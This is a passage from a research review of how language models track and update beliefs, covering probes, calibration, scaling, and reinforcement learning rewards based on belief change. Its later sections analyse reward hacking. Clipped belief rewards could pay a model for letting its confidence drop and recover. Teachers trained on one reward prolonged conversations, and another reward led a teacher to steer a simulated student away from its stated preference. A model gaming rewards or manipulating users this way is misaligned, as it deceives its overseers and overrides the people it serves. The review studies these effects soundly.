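The best control was a second student, trained on text that used the same eight directions but jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. On the original documents, its probe had an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. If a probe could infer something from the wording alone, it should have been able to do so with this student too. Most of the first student's R² of 0.49 therefore reflects recognising which direction is active, and only about 0.08 seems to come from knowing the ring. Jerpelea also found that the two students did equally well on the text before the first switch, where the ring gives no useful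 information. That supports the interpretation, although the interpretation still depends on a small difference between two trained models.

Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves form a ring in the activations, which is a separate question from how the activations represent beliefs about the current state. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because activations just after a switch still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions of the data.

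A more targeted search still found a circle. It explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives. In the control students, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle. The effect is modest, though, because by symmetry the average share explained across all 2,520 orders must be two sevenths, or 29%.

So the order in which a hidden variable changes can affect how a network arranges the variable's values, but here the effect was small. Jerpelea ran no interventions and so describes this evidence as correlational. The study also tests only whether the belief can be decoded, not whether it is calibrated.

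### Beliefs while reading a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used stories with nothing planted in them. After each sentence, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They did the same for six genres and six arbitrary concepts. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. In one story, the happiness rating drops when a boy falls down a hole, and it recovers after he rescues some trapped creatures.

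The researchers then gave the model the story without any question and fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for arbitrary concepts. The activations therefore contained the information behind the ratings before anyone asked for them. A predictor based only on the story's words would be a helpful comparison, since words such as "scared" and "alone" reveal a lot about the ratings.

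No external fact determines how sad a half-finished story is, so these ratings are not beliefs about a hidden state with a correct value. Calibration here can only mean agreement with the model's own answers, and even by that standard the raw probe was systematically biased. Bigelow and colleagues corrected it with isotonic regression, which stretches or compresses a scale without changing the order of the values.

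The steering test provides causal evidence. Adding the probe's direction to a single layer had no effect on the ratings, because later layers undid the change, but adding it across seven layers did change them. So when an intervention at one layer fails in other studies, the model may still be using the information. A vector built from a difference of averages, like the one in the coin experiments, changed the ratings when added to a single layer.

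Steering one concept also changed the ratings of related concepts. Pushing the model towards sadness raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings. Concepts whose ratings followed similar patterns affected each other more, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. For the arbitrary concepts, similarity didn't predict these effects. The experiment shows that these directions influence the ratings, but it doesn't test whether a new sentence changes the ratings by the right amount.

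*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations, makes small changes to dialogues, such as turning "he didn't" into "he did", and asks yes/no questions about them. To test how individual layers causally affect the answers, and which ones help or do harm, the study copied activations from the altered dialogue into the original and switched off parts of each layer. The study refers to "local world models", but it doesn't decode any beliefs and has no posterior to compare them with, so it can't show whether a model's uncertainty is well calibrated.

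### Decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and actions in games

A probe is more informative when researchers can compare its output with what the model writes and does. Sobotka and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a three-player version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word. The researchers decoded beliefs from the activations just before each action and compared them with the model's answers to direct questions.

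Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which was also the only case without a trained probe. For that word, the researchers compared the activations with the model's existing representations of the candidate words. The probes were trained on games with known answers, but the stated beliefs were not corrected using such games, so some of the probes' advantage may come from their training. Fitting a similar correction to the stated beliefs would make the comparison fairer.

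To test whether the probes did the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues fitted linear predictors to the raw information in the prompt. These predictors did nearly as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which only requires a tally. But they stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Both depend nonlinearly on the observations, so the network must have done some of the inference for them.

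The decoded beliefs were not reliably calibrated over time. In the two-action games, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient of the decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in those games and by the third turn in the other two games.

The link to actions was weak. Steering a model towards a different belief about its opponent brought its play closer to the expected response in about 70% of trials in the two-action games, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50%. Llama also strongly preferred the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but the probability was much lower when it was labelled B.

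Choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of the two-action games. However, the belief in this comparison is the opponent's mix of actions, the one fact that a simple tally estimates nearly as well. The result clearly shows that the models made poor use of what they had seen, but it is weaker evidence that they had worked something out internally and then failed to act on it.

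### Beliefs that are present but unused

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) separates decoding from use more cleanly. It examines two versions of Gemma 2 9B on a flight recommendation task. Over repeated rounds, the model sees which of three flights a user prefers and has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version had learned to copy the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and the other had learned from users' true choices.

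Probes recovered beliefs about these preferences from both versions. After four rounds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recovered beliefs from the exact posterior was 0.25 for the version trained on the assistant and 0.40 for the other. This divergence directly measures closeness to the Bayesian answer, but the probe's fitted weights could still hide a difference in scale.

The researchers then injected a different belief and checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian assistant's would. The version trained on the assistant scored 0.77 on this test and the other version scored 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. A random vector of the same size barely changed the answers. The intervention had to cover many tokens and eight layers, which suggests that the belief is spread out. Even in the version trained on the assistant, the belief could still be decoded from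 upper layers where changing it no longer had any effect.

Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the exact assistant's decision rule to the beliefs decoded from each model. This raised agreement with the assistant's recommendations only from 84% to 86% for the version trained on the assistant, but from 69% to 78% for the other version. The other version's activations therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully reflect.

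## How the results depend on model size and training

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of one model, so the difference they found came from training, not size. Auzina and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with the same method, which rewards questions that raise the log-probability of the secret word. Training made this log-probability rise faster and for longer over a game in the 4-billion-parameter model, but barely changed the curve in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers took this to suggest that the method works particularly well for models with "more calibrated internal world models".

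### The two Qwen3 models

The experiment doesn't test that explanation, though it may be right. The two models differ in knowledge and much else besides calibration, and the researchers didn't measure either model's calibration. Larger belief changes aren't evidence of calibration, since a model that counts every clue three times also makes larger changes. Both model sizes also passed the researchers' check of whether the belief signal was good enough to train on.

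The smaller model also won many more games after training:

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example questions | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Then rewarded for winning | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Or rewarded for winning and for belief change | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The full method multiplied the success rate of the fine-tuned model by 2.5 at both sizes. Compared with rewarding wins alone, it added 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger. Results on other tasks more strongly suggest that size helps. In the city game, for example, the corresponding gains were 3.6 points for the smaller model and 12.6 for the larger. The larger model probably did benefit more, but the smaller model's gains were large enough to suggest that the beliefs used to reward it were useful too.

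A model can win more often while its belief curve stays the same, possibly because the trained models name several candidates in one question and so can win without giving any single word a high probability. The curve may also average over different games before and after training. Suppose half the secret words are easy and half are hard. At turn 15, the fine-tuned model gives the easy words a log-probability of −2 and the hard ones −10, for an average of −6. Further training raises the hard words to −7 and lets the model win every easy game before turn 15. If finished games drop out of the average, the curve at turn 15 falls from −6 to −7, even though the model's beliefs have improved.

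In this game, training mattered more than size. The smallest model won no games before it was fine-tuned on example questions. Afterwards, it matched a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had no such training and won 9% of its games.

### Size in the other studies

Most of the other comparisons cover a wider range of model sizes. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) also measured calibration in the usual sense, by comparing models' confidence in their answers with how often those answers were right.

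| Study | Measure | Parameters (billions) | As size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Coherence with the model's own likelihoods | 0.1 to 15, base models | Rises |
| Samanta and colleagues | Inferring a user's type | 3 to 70, instruction-tuned | Improves |
| Samanta and colleagues | Predicting the user's rating of a new film | 3 to 70, instruction-tuned | Gets worse |
| Li and colleagues | Evidence weight of 64 coin tosses | 8 to 397, chat models | Gets no closer to 64 |
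| Nakkiran and colleagues | Calibration of answers | 0.5 to 72, base models | No clear change |

These results are compatible because each measure can change without the others. The coherence test uses one piece of evidence at a time and ignores the overall scale of the updates, so it can't show whether a model overreacts or how much weight the model gives to 64 observations together. A model can get better at identifying a user's type and still forecast badly if it puts nearly all its probability on one rating. A model can also predict the next coin toss correctly while treating a long record as if it were short.

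The models in the table also differ in ways other than size. Two rows describe base models and three describe models with further training. Even within a family, a larger model may come from a different release, as with the Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 models that Imran and colleagues compared. The effect of the amount of training is easier to isolate in the Pythia models, because their developers released checkpoints from different stages. In four Pythia models, coherence tended to rise with more training, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

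Across the models that Imran and colleagues tested, coherence also correlated significantly with scores on four of six benchmarks of general ability, including tests of difficult mathematics and science. The correlation with MuSR was positive but not significant. In MuSR, models must draw conclusions from clues scattered through a story, which makes it the benchmark most like tracking a hidden state. It may have been too hard for models of this size to show a clear trend.

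### Knowledge and the use of several clues

The larger models in BayesBench were better at inferring a user's type even without film titles, so knowing more about the possible answers can be at most part of the reason larger models update better. The trends were similar when Samanta and colleagues left the real titles in.

Knowledge probably matters more in twenty questions. In one published game, the 1.7-billion-parameter model asked about "a dessert apple or a pomme de terre apple", although *pomme de terre* is French for potato. Both trained models also gave Granny Smith, a green apple, as an example of a red one. A model that wrongly classifies honeycrisp apples as green should lower its probability for "honeycrisp" when told that the secret is a red apple. That update would be coherent, and the error would be in the model's knowledge of apples. A researcher could check for such errors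 by telling each model the secret word and asking it the questions from the game, then keep only the words for which every model answers correctly.

Larger models also seem better at using information that arrives over a conversation. In the medical triage task, Samanta and colleagues gave models the same symptoms either as plain facts or through a simulated patient who reported them accurately. The conversation lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, showed no clear difference. The simulated patient's wording and the model's own replies also differed from the plain version, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well models combine evidence.

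In coin experiments by Li and colleagues, models estimated the expected number of heads from a record of 64 tosses. The slope of their estimates against the record was at most 0.32 in the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B. Size can't explain all of this improvement, since the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion one. Even the models that read the proportion well gave the record too little weight when new tosses arrived. Larger and newer models appear to be better at judging what the evidence points to than at tracking how much evidence there is.

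### Sharper probabilities

Many of the differences between sizes could come from larger models giving more extreme probabilities. Suppose a model's true estimate is p, but it reports a sharper probability, q:

log [q / (1 − q)] = k × log [p / (1 − p)]

With k = 3, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.93, and 0.50 stays at 0.50. The hypotheses keep the same ranking. If larger models have better estimates and a larger k, they will separate differently biased coins more clearly and also overshoot the exact answer, as in BayesBench.

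Sharpening doesn't explain the errors in evidence weight, because evidence weight is a ratio and most of sharpening's effect cancels out. Correcting overconfidence would therefore leave much of this error in place.

### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, probably makes a model's probabilities sharper. Every base model that Imran and colleagues tested updated by less than its own likelihoods implied, while the larger instruction-tuned models in BayesBench often updated too much. The tasks were different, so this contrast is only suggestive, but older research on calibration also suggests that post-training has this effect.

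Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration on multiple-choice questions in 2022. Nakkiran and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that larger base models were better calibrated and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often made calibration worse. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for a similar finding, that the pretrained model was well calibrated until post-training.

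Multiple-choice questions are convenient because one letter stands for the whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on questions where the same answer could be worded as "Paris" or "It's Paris". They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group had the right answer.

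The researchers ran more than 650 tests of this kind on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error showed no relation to accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

The researchers explain the good calibration of base models by the way those models learn. A base model is trained to minimize the negative log-probability of real text. Suppose it gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Treating all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is

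−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. If a model can easily learn an adjustment like this, training should already have made it. This isn't a full proof, because training may not make every easy improvement of this kind.

A reward for correct answers has a different effect, as Wagner and Abend's coin example suggests. If "heads" is right 60% of the time and a model says "heads" with probability q, its expected reward is

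0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the training pushes the model towards always saying "heads", however uncertain the outcome is.

The most direct evidence comes from three versions of Mistral 7B, all the same size. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with *direct preference optimization*, was much less well calibrated. This method trains a model to favour responses that a judge preferred over ones the judge rejected, and it does not reward accurate probabilities. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it shows that calibration can change a great deal while the number of parameters stays the same.

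Post-training can improve calibration rather than worsen it. Igoe and colleagues improved a model's calibration on scientific evidence by basing its reward on the Brier score. The choice of reward seems to matter more than whether the training uses reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning before answering

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that written reasoning harmed calibration on mathematics problems, even in base models. This seems to conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues and of Filbry and colleagues that reasoning brought belief updates much closer to Bayes' rule. The results probably differ because the studies read out the models' beliefs in different ways.

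Suppose a base model reasons through a problem 50 times, reaching the right answer 30 times and making scattered mistakes in the other 20, so its measured confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly all such problems, the model is badly underconfident by this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern in base models on school mathematics problems. By contrast, in the coin experiments a model reasoned and then gave a numerical estimate. Reasoning improved the calculation behind that estimate, and the researchers did not measure confidence by the spread between repeated answers.

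Reasoning affects calibration because, to adjust its confidence in an answer, a model needs some idea of what it will answer before it starts writing. Predicting the answer is easy for a question like the capital of France but hard for a problem that takes many steps. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a little extra training to predict their own final answers immediately. Where a model learned to do this well, its original answers were also well calibrated. The failures were mostly in the tests with written reasoning, but they also included the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it had to answer in full sentences, so size may matter for the smallest models.

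These results don't show whether reasoning would close the gap between the two Qwen3 models in twenty questions, because Auzina and colleagues ran both with reasoning switched off. The three open-weight models whose evidence weights recovered with reasoning had between 27 and 122 billion parameters. A model with 1.7 billion might lose track of the clues while writing them down.

### What researchers can measure on closed models

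Most leading commercial models return text without token probabilities. Researchers can still ask such a model for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other, or compare them with an exact posterior. They can also measure evidence weight, as Li and colleagues did with three commercial models. However, they can't decode beliefs from the model's activations or measure ΔBelief in its original form.

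Repeated sampling is a partial substitute. If a model names the secret word in 12 of 50 samples, the word's probability is about 0.24. But distinguishing a probability of 0.60 from one of 0.65 takes about 750 samples per reading for the difference to be twice its standard error. A word with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. Sampling therefore can't track most of the early changes in an open game, where the target's probability may start far below 0.001.

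Li and colleagues faced the same problem with the three largest open-weight models in their study, which they accessed through an online service. They sampled most prompts four times and the most important ones 32 times, which was enough to estimate averages over many prompts but not to get a precise estimate for any single prompt.

Reasoning makes sampled answers harder to interpret. Each sample contains a new chain of thought, so differences between answers reflect mistakes in the reasoning as well as the model's uncertainty about the hidden state. Stated probabilities avoid this problem, but they may leave out some of what the model has inferred. In the early rounds of the games studied by Sobotka and colleagues, belief updates decoded from open-weight models were much more coherent than the updates those models stated.

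Commercial developers also rarely publish parameter counts. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses about the right weight, but outsiders can't tell how much size, training or hidden reasoning contributed.

### An experiment that separates size from training

A better experiment would use one family of open-weight models in at least four sizes, and at each size would test the base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers would need to do the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning themselves, because developers don't always train every size the same way.

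All the models would read the same transcripts, with truthful answers and a fixed list of words that every model knows, so the researchers could compute the exact posterior after each turn. They would measure each model's probabilities over the whole list, fit the slope of its updates against the exact updates, and repeat the test with reasoning switched on.

Suppose the slope, which should be 1, is 0.4 for the small base model and 0.5 for the large one. After reinforcement learning, the slopes are 0.6 and 1.5. The difference between the models grows from 0.1 to 0.9 because training raised the large model's slope more. Someone who tested only the trained models would attribute the whole difference to size. Several training runs per size would show how much of these differences could be due to chance.

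Testing the claim about calibrated world models still requires changing calibration while keeping model size fixed. The researchers could fine-tune one copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on exact posteriors from practice games and another copy on the same games with the posteriors shuffled, then give both copies the belief-change training and test them on the same new transcripts. If only the first copy's beliefs started to rise faster, the result would support Auzina and colleagues' explanation. If neither copy changed, the smaller model probably lacks something else, such as knowledge of the words or the ability to combine many clues at once. Simply making the model's probabilities more or less extreme wouldn't be enough for this test, because that would mostly rescale the reward for belief change.

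## Using belief change to train models, and whether they act on their beliefs

The belief-change training in that proposal is ΔBelief-RL, which Auzina and colleagues applied to both Qwen3 models. In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and training makes the moves that earned more reward more probable. The usual reward in twenty questions depends only on whether the model wins, so it can't show which questions helped. ΔBelief-RL also rewards each turn that raises the probability of the secret word.

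### How ΔBelief-RL credits a question

The reward for turn t is

r_t = outcome + λ × max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + penalties

Each turn's outcome term is 2 if the game is won and 0 if it is lost. The max function replaces any fall in the secret word's log-probability with zero, and λ weights the belief term. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of each move with a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come. ΔBelief-RL doesn't need one, because it uses the change in the model's own log-probability to estimate progress.

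To turn rewards into updates, the model plays 16 games with the same secret word, and training compares the games turn by turn:

advantage = (reward at turn t − group mean at turn t) / group standard deviation at turn t

A positive advantage makes the question's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose four games all end in defeat, and their ΔBeliefs at turn 5 are 1.4, 0.7, 0.1 and −1.5. With λ = 0.1, the belief rewards are 0.14, 0.07, 0.01 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.8 and −1.0. If only the outcome were rewarded, all four games would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. Groups in which every game is lost are common with hard words. In eight attempts per word, the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model found only 32% of the test words at least once.

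Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, doubling λ would leave all four unchanged, so λ matters only when the outcomes or penalties also differ within a group. The comparison is also rough, because the games have diverged by turn 5. If the model identifies the secret as an apple at turn 4 of one game, it has little left to gain, so its later questions in that game can look worse than average.

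The formula can't fully explain the effect of the 0.05 penalty. If the penalty applied at every turn of every game, it would cancel when training subtracts the group mean. Yet the researchers found that it had the largest effect of all the signals they added to stabilise training. Their code may penalise longer games more in some way that the formula omits.

### Results and transfer

On the test words, models trained with ΔBelief-RL succeeded 24.8% of the time for the smaller model and 33.7% for the larger, 8 to 9 percentage points more than with outcome training. An appendix gives 35.7% for the larger model without explaining the difference. With larger models as the answerer, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still won 31% to 38% of its games.

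ΔBelief-RL adds a belief term to the reward, but it also computes an advantage for each turn, whereas the outcome-trained models used one for the whole game. Some of its gain over outcome training could therefore come from the turn-level advantages. In a test of different reward combinations, success on the training words was highest when the reward included every signal, which suggests that the belief term helps too. Training a model with turn-level advantages but no belief term (λ = 0), and scoring it on the test words, would show how much the belief term contributes.

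The best value of λ was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. This is unsurprising given the scale of the rewards. At λ = 0.1, an ideal reasoner earns 0.07 for a question that splits the candidates evenly, slightly more than the turn penalty. But the largest raw change, about 24 nats, earns 2.4 at λ = 0.1, more than the reward for a win, and would earn 12 at λ = 0.5.

Without clipping, training went noticeably worse, because large negative changes could outweigh the outcome reward. Passing each change through a tanh function also did worse, as did measuring belief with a lagged copy of the model. The researchers attribute the lagged copy's results to large, often negative updates, so that test doesn't show whether a lagged copy would help if its changes were clipped.

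The trained models also improved on tasks that were not in their training. Compared with outcome training, ΔBelief-RL raised success in a murder mystery game by 24.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 28.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. In a customer service task, the gains were 5.1 and 11.1 points. The murder mystery has only 50 cases with at most five suspects each, so the size of that gain is uncertain. When the researchers extended twenty questions to 50 turns, the larger model's lead over outcome training grew to 26 points.

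In one published example, a customer service game, the customer's car vibrates because of a worn engine mount. The ΔBelief-trained model asked about the engine, oil, spark plugs and fuel, and found the mount on its tenth question. The outcome-trained model used most of its 20 questions to ask about the make of the car and failed. The simulated customer contributed to the failure by repeatedly switching between saying the car was a Honda and saying it was a Toyota.

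### Naming several examples in one question

The rules of twenty questions reward the trained models' habit of naming a category along with its best-known members. Suppose 16 equally likely words remain, and eight of them are fruits. "Is it a fruit?" gives an ideal reasoner 0.69 nats on average. "Is it a fruit, such as an apple, a banana or a grape?" wins the game in 3 of the 16 cases, gets "yes" in 5 and "no" in 8, and gives 1.02 nats on average. Both the outcome reward and the belief reward therefore favour the longer question.

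The habit accounts for some of the success in this game, and it would help less under rules that require a single guess. It also appeared in the city game, despite the check against proposing several cities. In one published win, the model asked whether the city was a religious or cultural centre "such as Varanasi, Delhi, or Kolkata".

A model can name many examples in its questions without using the answers it gets. In the published "honeycrisp" game, the larger model's tenth question asked whether the fruit was an apple, pear or orange, and the answer was yes. Five of its next six questions named only other fruits, such as bananas, grapes and pineapples. It had already named bananas and grapes in its ninth question, which would have ended the game if either had been the secret. The model won, but it wasted a quarter of its turns. This is a single game, but the researchers chose to publish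 it, and the model had already been trained for belief change.

### What clipping at zero changes

Without clipping, the total belief reward of a game depends only on the first and last log-probabilities. If the log-probability goes from −6 to −4, back to −6 and up to −4 again, the changes are 2, −2 and 2, for a total of 2. Clipping turns the −2 into zero, so the total becomes 4, and the model earns the same progress twice. In general,

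sum of clipped changes = net change + sum of all the falls

A model could therefore collect more belief reward by letting its belief get worse and then improve again. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that explains why the unclipped version is safer. The theorem covers *potential-based reward shaping*, in which each turn's bonus is the discount factor times some fixed function of the new belief, minus the same function of the old belief. Adding such a bonus doesn't change which policy is best. Clipped changes don't have that form, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

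The theorem also has limits. It applies only to the best possible policy, which a training run may never reach. When a conversation has a fixed end, the model is still rewarded for its final belief. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which applies shaping to written reasoning, uses this to simplify its reward, because the differences over a whole response add up to the value of the final state. The theorem also requires the function of belief to stay fixed, but in ΔBelief-RL the belief comes from the model that is learning.

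Turn-level advantages make deliberate cycling less likely. Each turn's advantage includes only its own belief reward, so a question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the recovery that follows. However, clipping still gives a question that lowers the belief by five nats the same reward as a useless one, and it still rewards a question that only reverses an earlier drop as if it were progress.

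Auzina and colleagues don't report testing for beliefs that fall and then recover. Games got shorter during training and contained fewer repeated questions, which is some evidence against widespread stalling. A simple check would be to record the sum of clipped changes and the net change for every game. If the gap between them grew during training, the model would be earning reward for regaining confidence it had lost.

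The second problem, which relates more directly to calibration, is that clipping rewards a model for jumping to conclusions. Suppose two words remain, equally likely, and the next answer gives no information about which is right. A calibrated model stays at 0.5 and gets a reward of zero. An overconfident model picks one of the words at random and gives it 0.99. Its reward is 0.68 nats if it picked the right word and −3.91 if it didn't, which averages −1.61. Clipping sets the negative reward to zero, which raises the average to 0.34. The pressure toward overconfidence is indirect, since training adjusts the questions a model writes and not its belief readout. Measuring calibration before and after training would show whether the pressure has any effect.

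Clipping has a purpose, because many falls in belief come from the answerer's mistakes and not from bad questions. Another option is to put a floor under the belief instead of under its change, as Filbry and colleagues do. That would limit the size of each change in both directions, and the changes would still add up to the net gain. The researchers didn't include this option when they compared versions of the reward.

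### Rewards that also count falls

Other groups have built rewards from the same quantity without clipping. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that answer questions by searching the web. The reward for each turn is the change in the correct answer's average log-probability per token, whether positive or negative. The final answer earns a separate reward for its word overlap with the correct one.

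Their elicitation prompt should make the token readout much less sensitive to the model's growing readiness to guess. Before the answer, it inserts a fixed thought that there is now enough information to answer, so the model is always at the point of answering. Dividing by the number of tokens is harmless here, because all the attempts in a group share the same correct answer and standardising the rewards within the group cancels the division.

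Each turn receives its own standardised reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones, so a search that helps only three turns later is still rewarded. But standardising subtracts the group's average gain, so the rewards no longer add up to the total gain. If the average is 0.5 nats, a search that gains 0.2 gets a negative reward. If most searches mislead the model and the average is −0.3, a search that changes nothing gets a positive reward, and an agent could in principle increase its reward by taking empty turns.

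Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines and better use of training data, especially for smaller models. Xie et al. (2026), in *TIPS*, also use potential-based shaping for search agents. Their method improved Qwen 2.5 7B's exact-match scores by 11.8% over PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Rewarding belief change seems to help beyond guessing games, though search scores don't measure whether the beliefs became better calibrated.

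CURIO, a method from Wan and colleagues, rewards a model for learning about its user. In one task, a teacher model talks to a simulated student whose preferred learning style is hidden. After each reply, a separate Gemma 7B model estimates the probability of each style, and the teacher gets a reward based on the probability of the true one. The Gemma model doesn't change during training, so the teacher can't raise its reward by changing how belief is measured.

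They also tested a version that rewards the level of belief at each turn instead of its change. If the classifier gives the true style a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, that version gives a reward of 0.4 at every turn, for a total of 4.0 over ten turns. The difference version gives 0.4 once. As the theory predicts, teachers trained with the level reward learned to prolong their conversations. In 81% of direct comparisons, a judge model preferred the conversations of teachers trained on log-probability differences. The result shows that models learn to exploit belief rewards that count the same knowledge more than once, which is a separate problem from clipping.

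The difference rewards also made teaching more personal. On personalisation, the judge preferred the resulting conversations to those from ordinary training in about three quarters of comparisons. On overall quality, it preferred them in 57.5% of comparisons when the reward was the change in log-probability, but in 40% when it was the change in plain probability.

When the reward was for certainty alone, the teacher was rewarded for making the classifier more confident, whether or not the classifier was right. The teacher started steering students towards one style, and in one example insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. This can happen because a model can influence which preference a user displays, whereas it can't change a secret word. Rewarding the teacher for making the classifier more confident in the user's true preference avoids some of this steering,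 but requires knowing that preference.

The main design choices compare as follows:

| Method | Whose belief | Changes that count | Credit for later belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | the model in training | rises only | no |
| Wang and colleagues | the model in training | rises and falls | yes, discounted |
| CURIO, difference version | a fixed classifier | rises and falls | yes |

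*CIGPO* (2026) measures the correct answer's log-probability with a frozen reference copy of the model. This keeps the reward from drifting as the model changes, but the reward may undervalue evidence that the improved model can use and the copy can't. *InfoPO* (2026) doesn't require a known answer. It compares the agent's next action with the user's feedback visible and with it hidden, and rewards turns where the feedback makes a difference. This could also reward turns with misleading feedback, which changes the next action too.

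### Scoring actions against the exact posterior

These methods all reward information about the answer, but none directly teaches a model when it has enough to answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that decision with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs.

In one of their tasks, an object is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it must be under cup 2 or cup 4. An outcome reward gives full credit for guessing cup 4 if the object is there. Averaged over enough games, lifting another cup would still score higher, because the guess is right only half the time. But in a limited number of games, lucky guesses add a lot of noise, and when every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward, so there is nothing to compare.

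Because the simulator knows the rules, it can compute the exact posterior after every step. A teacher program uses that posterior to look ahead and gives a probability to each possible action. The reward is

reward = ln(teacher's probability of the agent's action)

In the example, lifting either remaining cup earns 0.00. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42 whether or not the object is there, because the teacher gives that action a probability of only about 0.0006. The agent also tries several actions from the same history, so training compares choices made with the same evidence, whereas ΔBelief-RL makes a rougher comparison between games that have diverged.

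Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks, two of which the models never saw in training. Accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark, by 17.1 points on average. About 4 of those points came from having the model write down its belief before acting, which helped even without training. Outcome training with a similar learning rule lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. Training with a reward from another language model, which judged each written belief against the true answer, raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

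### Answers that contradict the stated belief

The readout in this study is a line that the agent writes before each action, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". It lists possible answers without probabilities. The line is *exact* if it lists every answer the evidence still allows and no others.

Before training, the models often did not act on their own lines. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line named several answers, they answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

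The lines themselves didn't consistently improve. These are the results on new games from the training tasks, with the untrained models also writing belief lines:

| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Answers given too early | Exact belief lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 38% → 49% | 64% → 35% | 48% → 60% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 25% → 36% | 95% → 35% | 47% → 41% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 24% → 31% | 89% → 43% | 48% → 46% |

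After training, both Qwen3-VL models won more games, but their belief lines became slightly less exact, partly because the trained agents reached later, harder positions. In positions that both the trained and untrained versions reached while several answers remained, the trained agents' lines were exact more often. So training made them more careful about ruling answers out, but not better at reading the evidence overall.

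On the same tasks, training raised accuracy by 18.1 points compared with models that wrote no belief line. Sin and colleagues attribute a gain of 26.7 points to waiting for more evidence before answering, and a loss of 8.5 points to being less accurate with the same amount of evidence. The trained agents gathered more evidence by taking more steps, which were no more informative than before.

Waiting has drawbacks. For Qwen3-VL 4B, the share of all episodes that ended without an answer rose from 1% to 9%. When the model answered with sufficient evidence, its accuracy fell from 87% before training to 72% after. In many of these errors, the model misread an observation and then acted on its mistaken belief, giving the wrong answer in its belief line.

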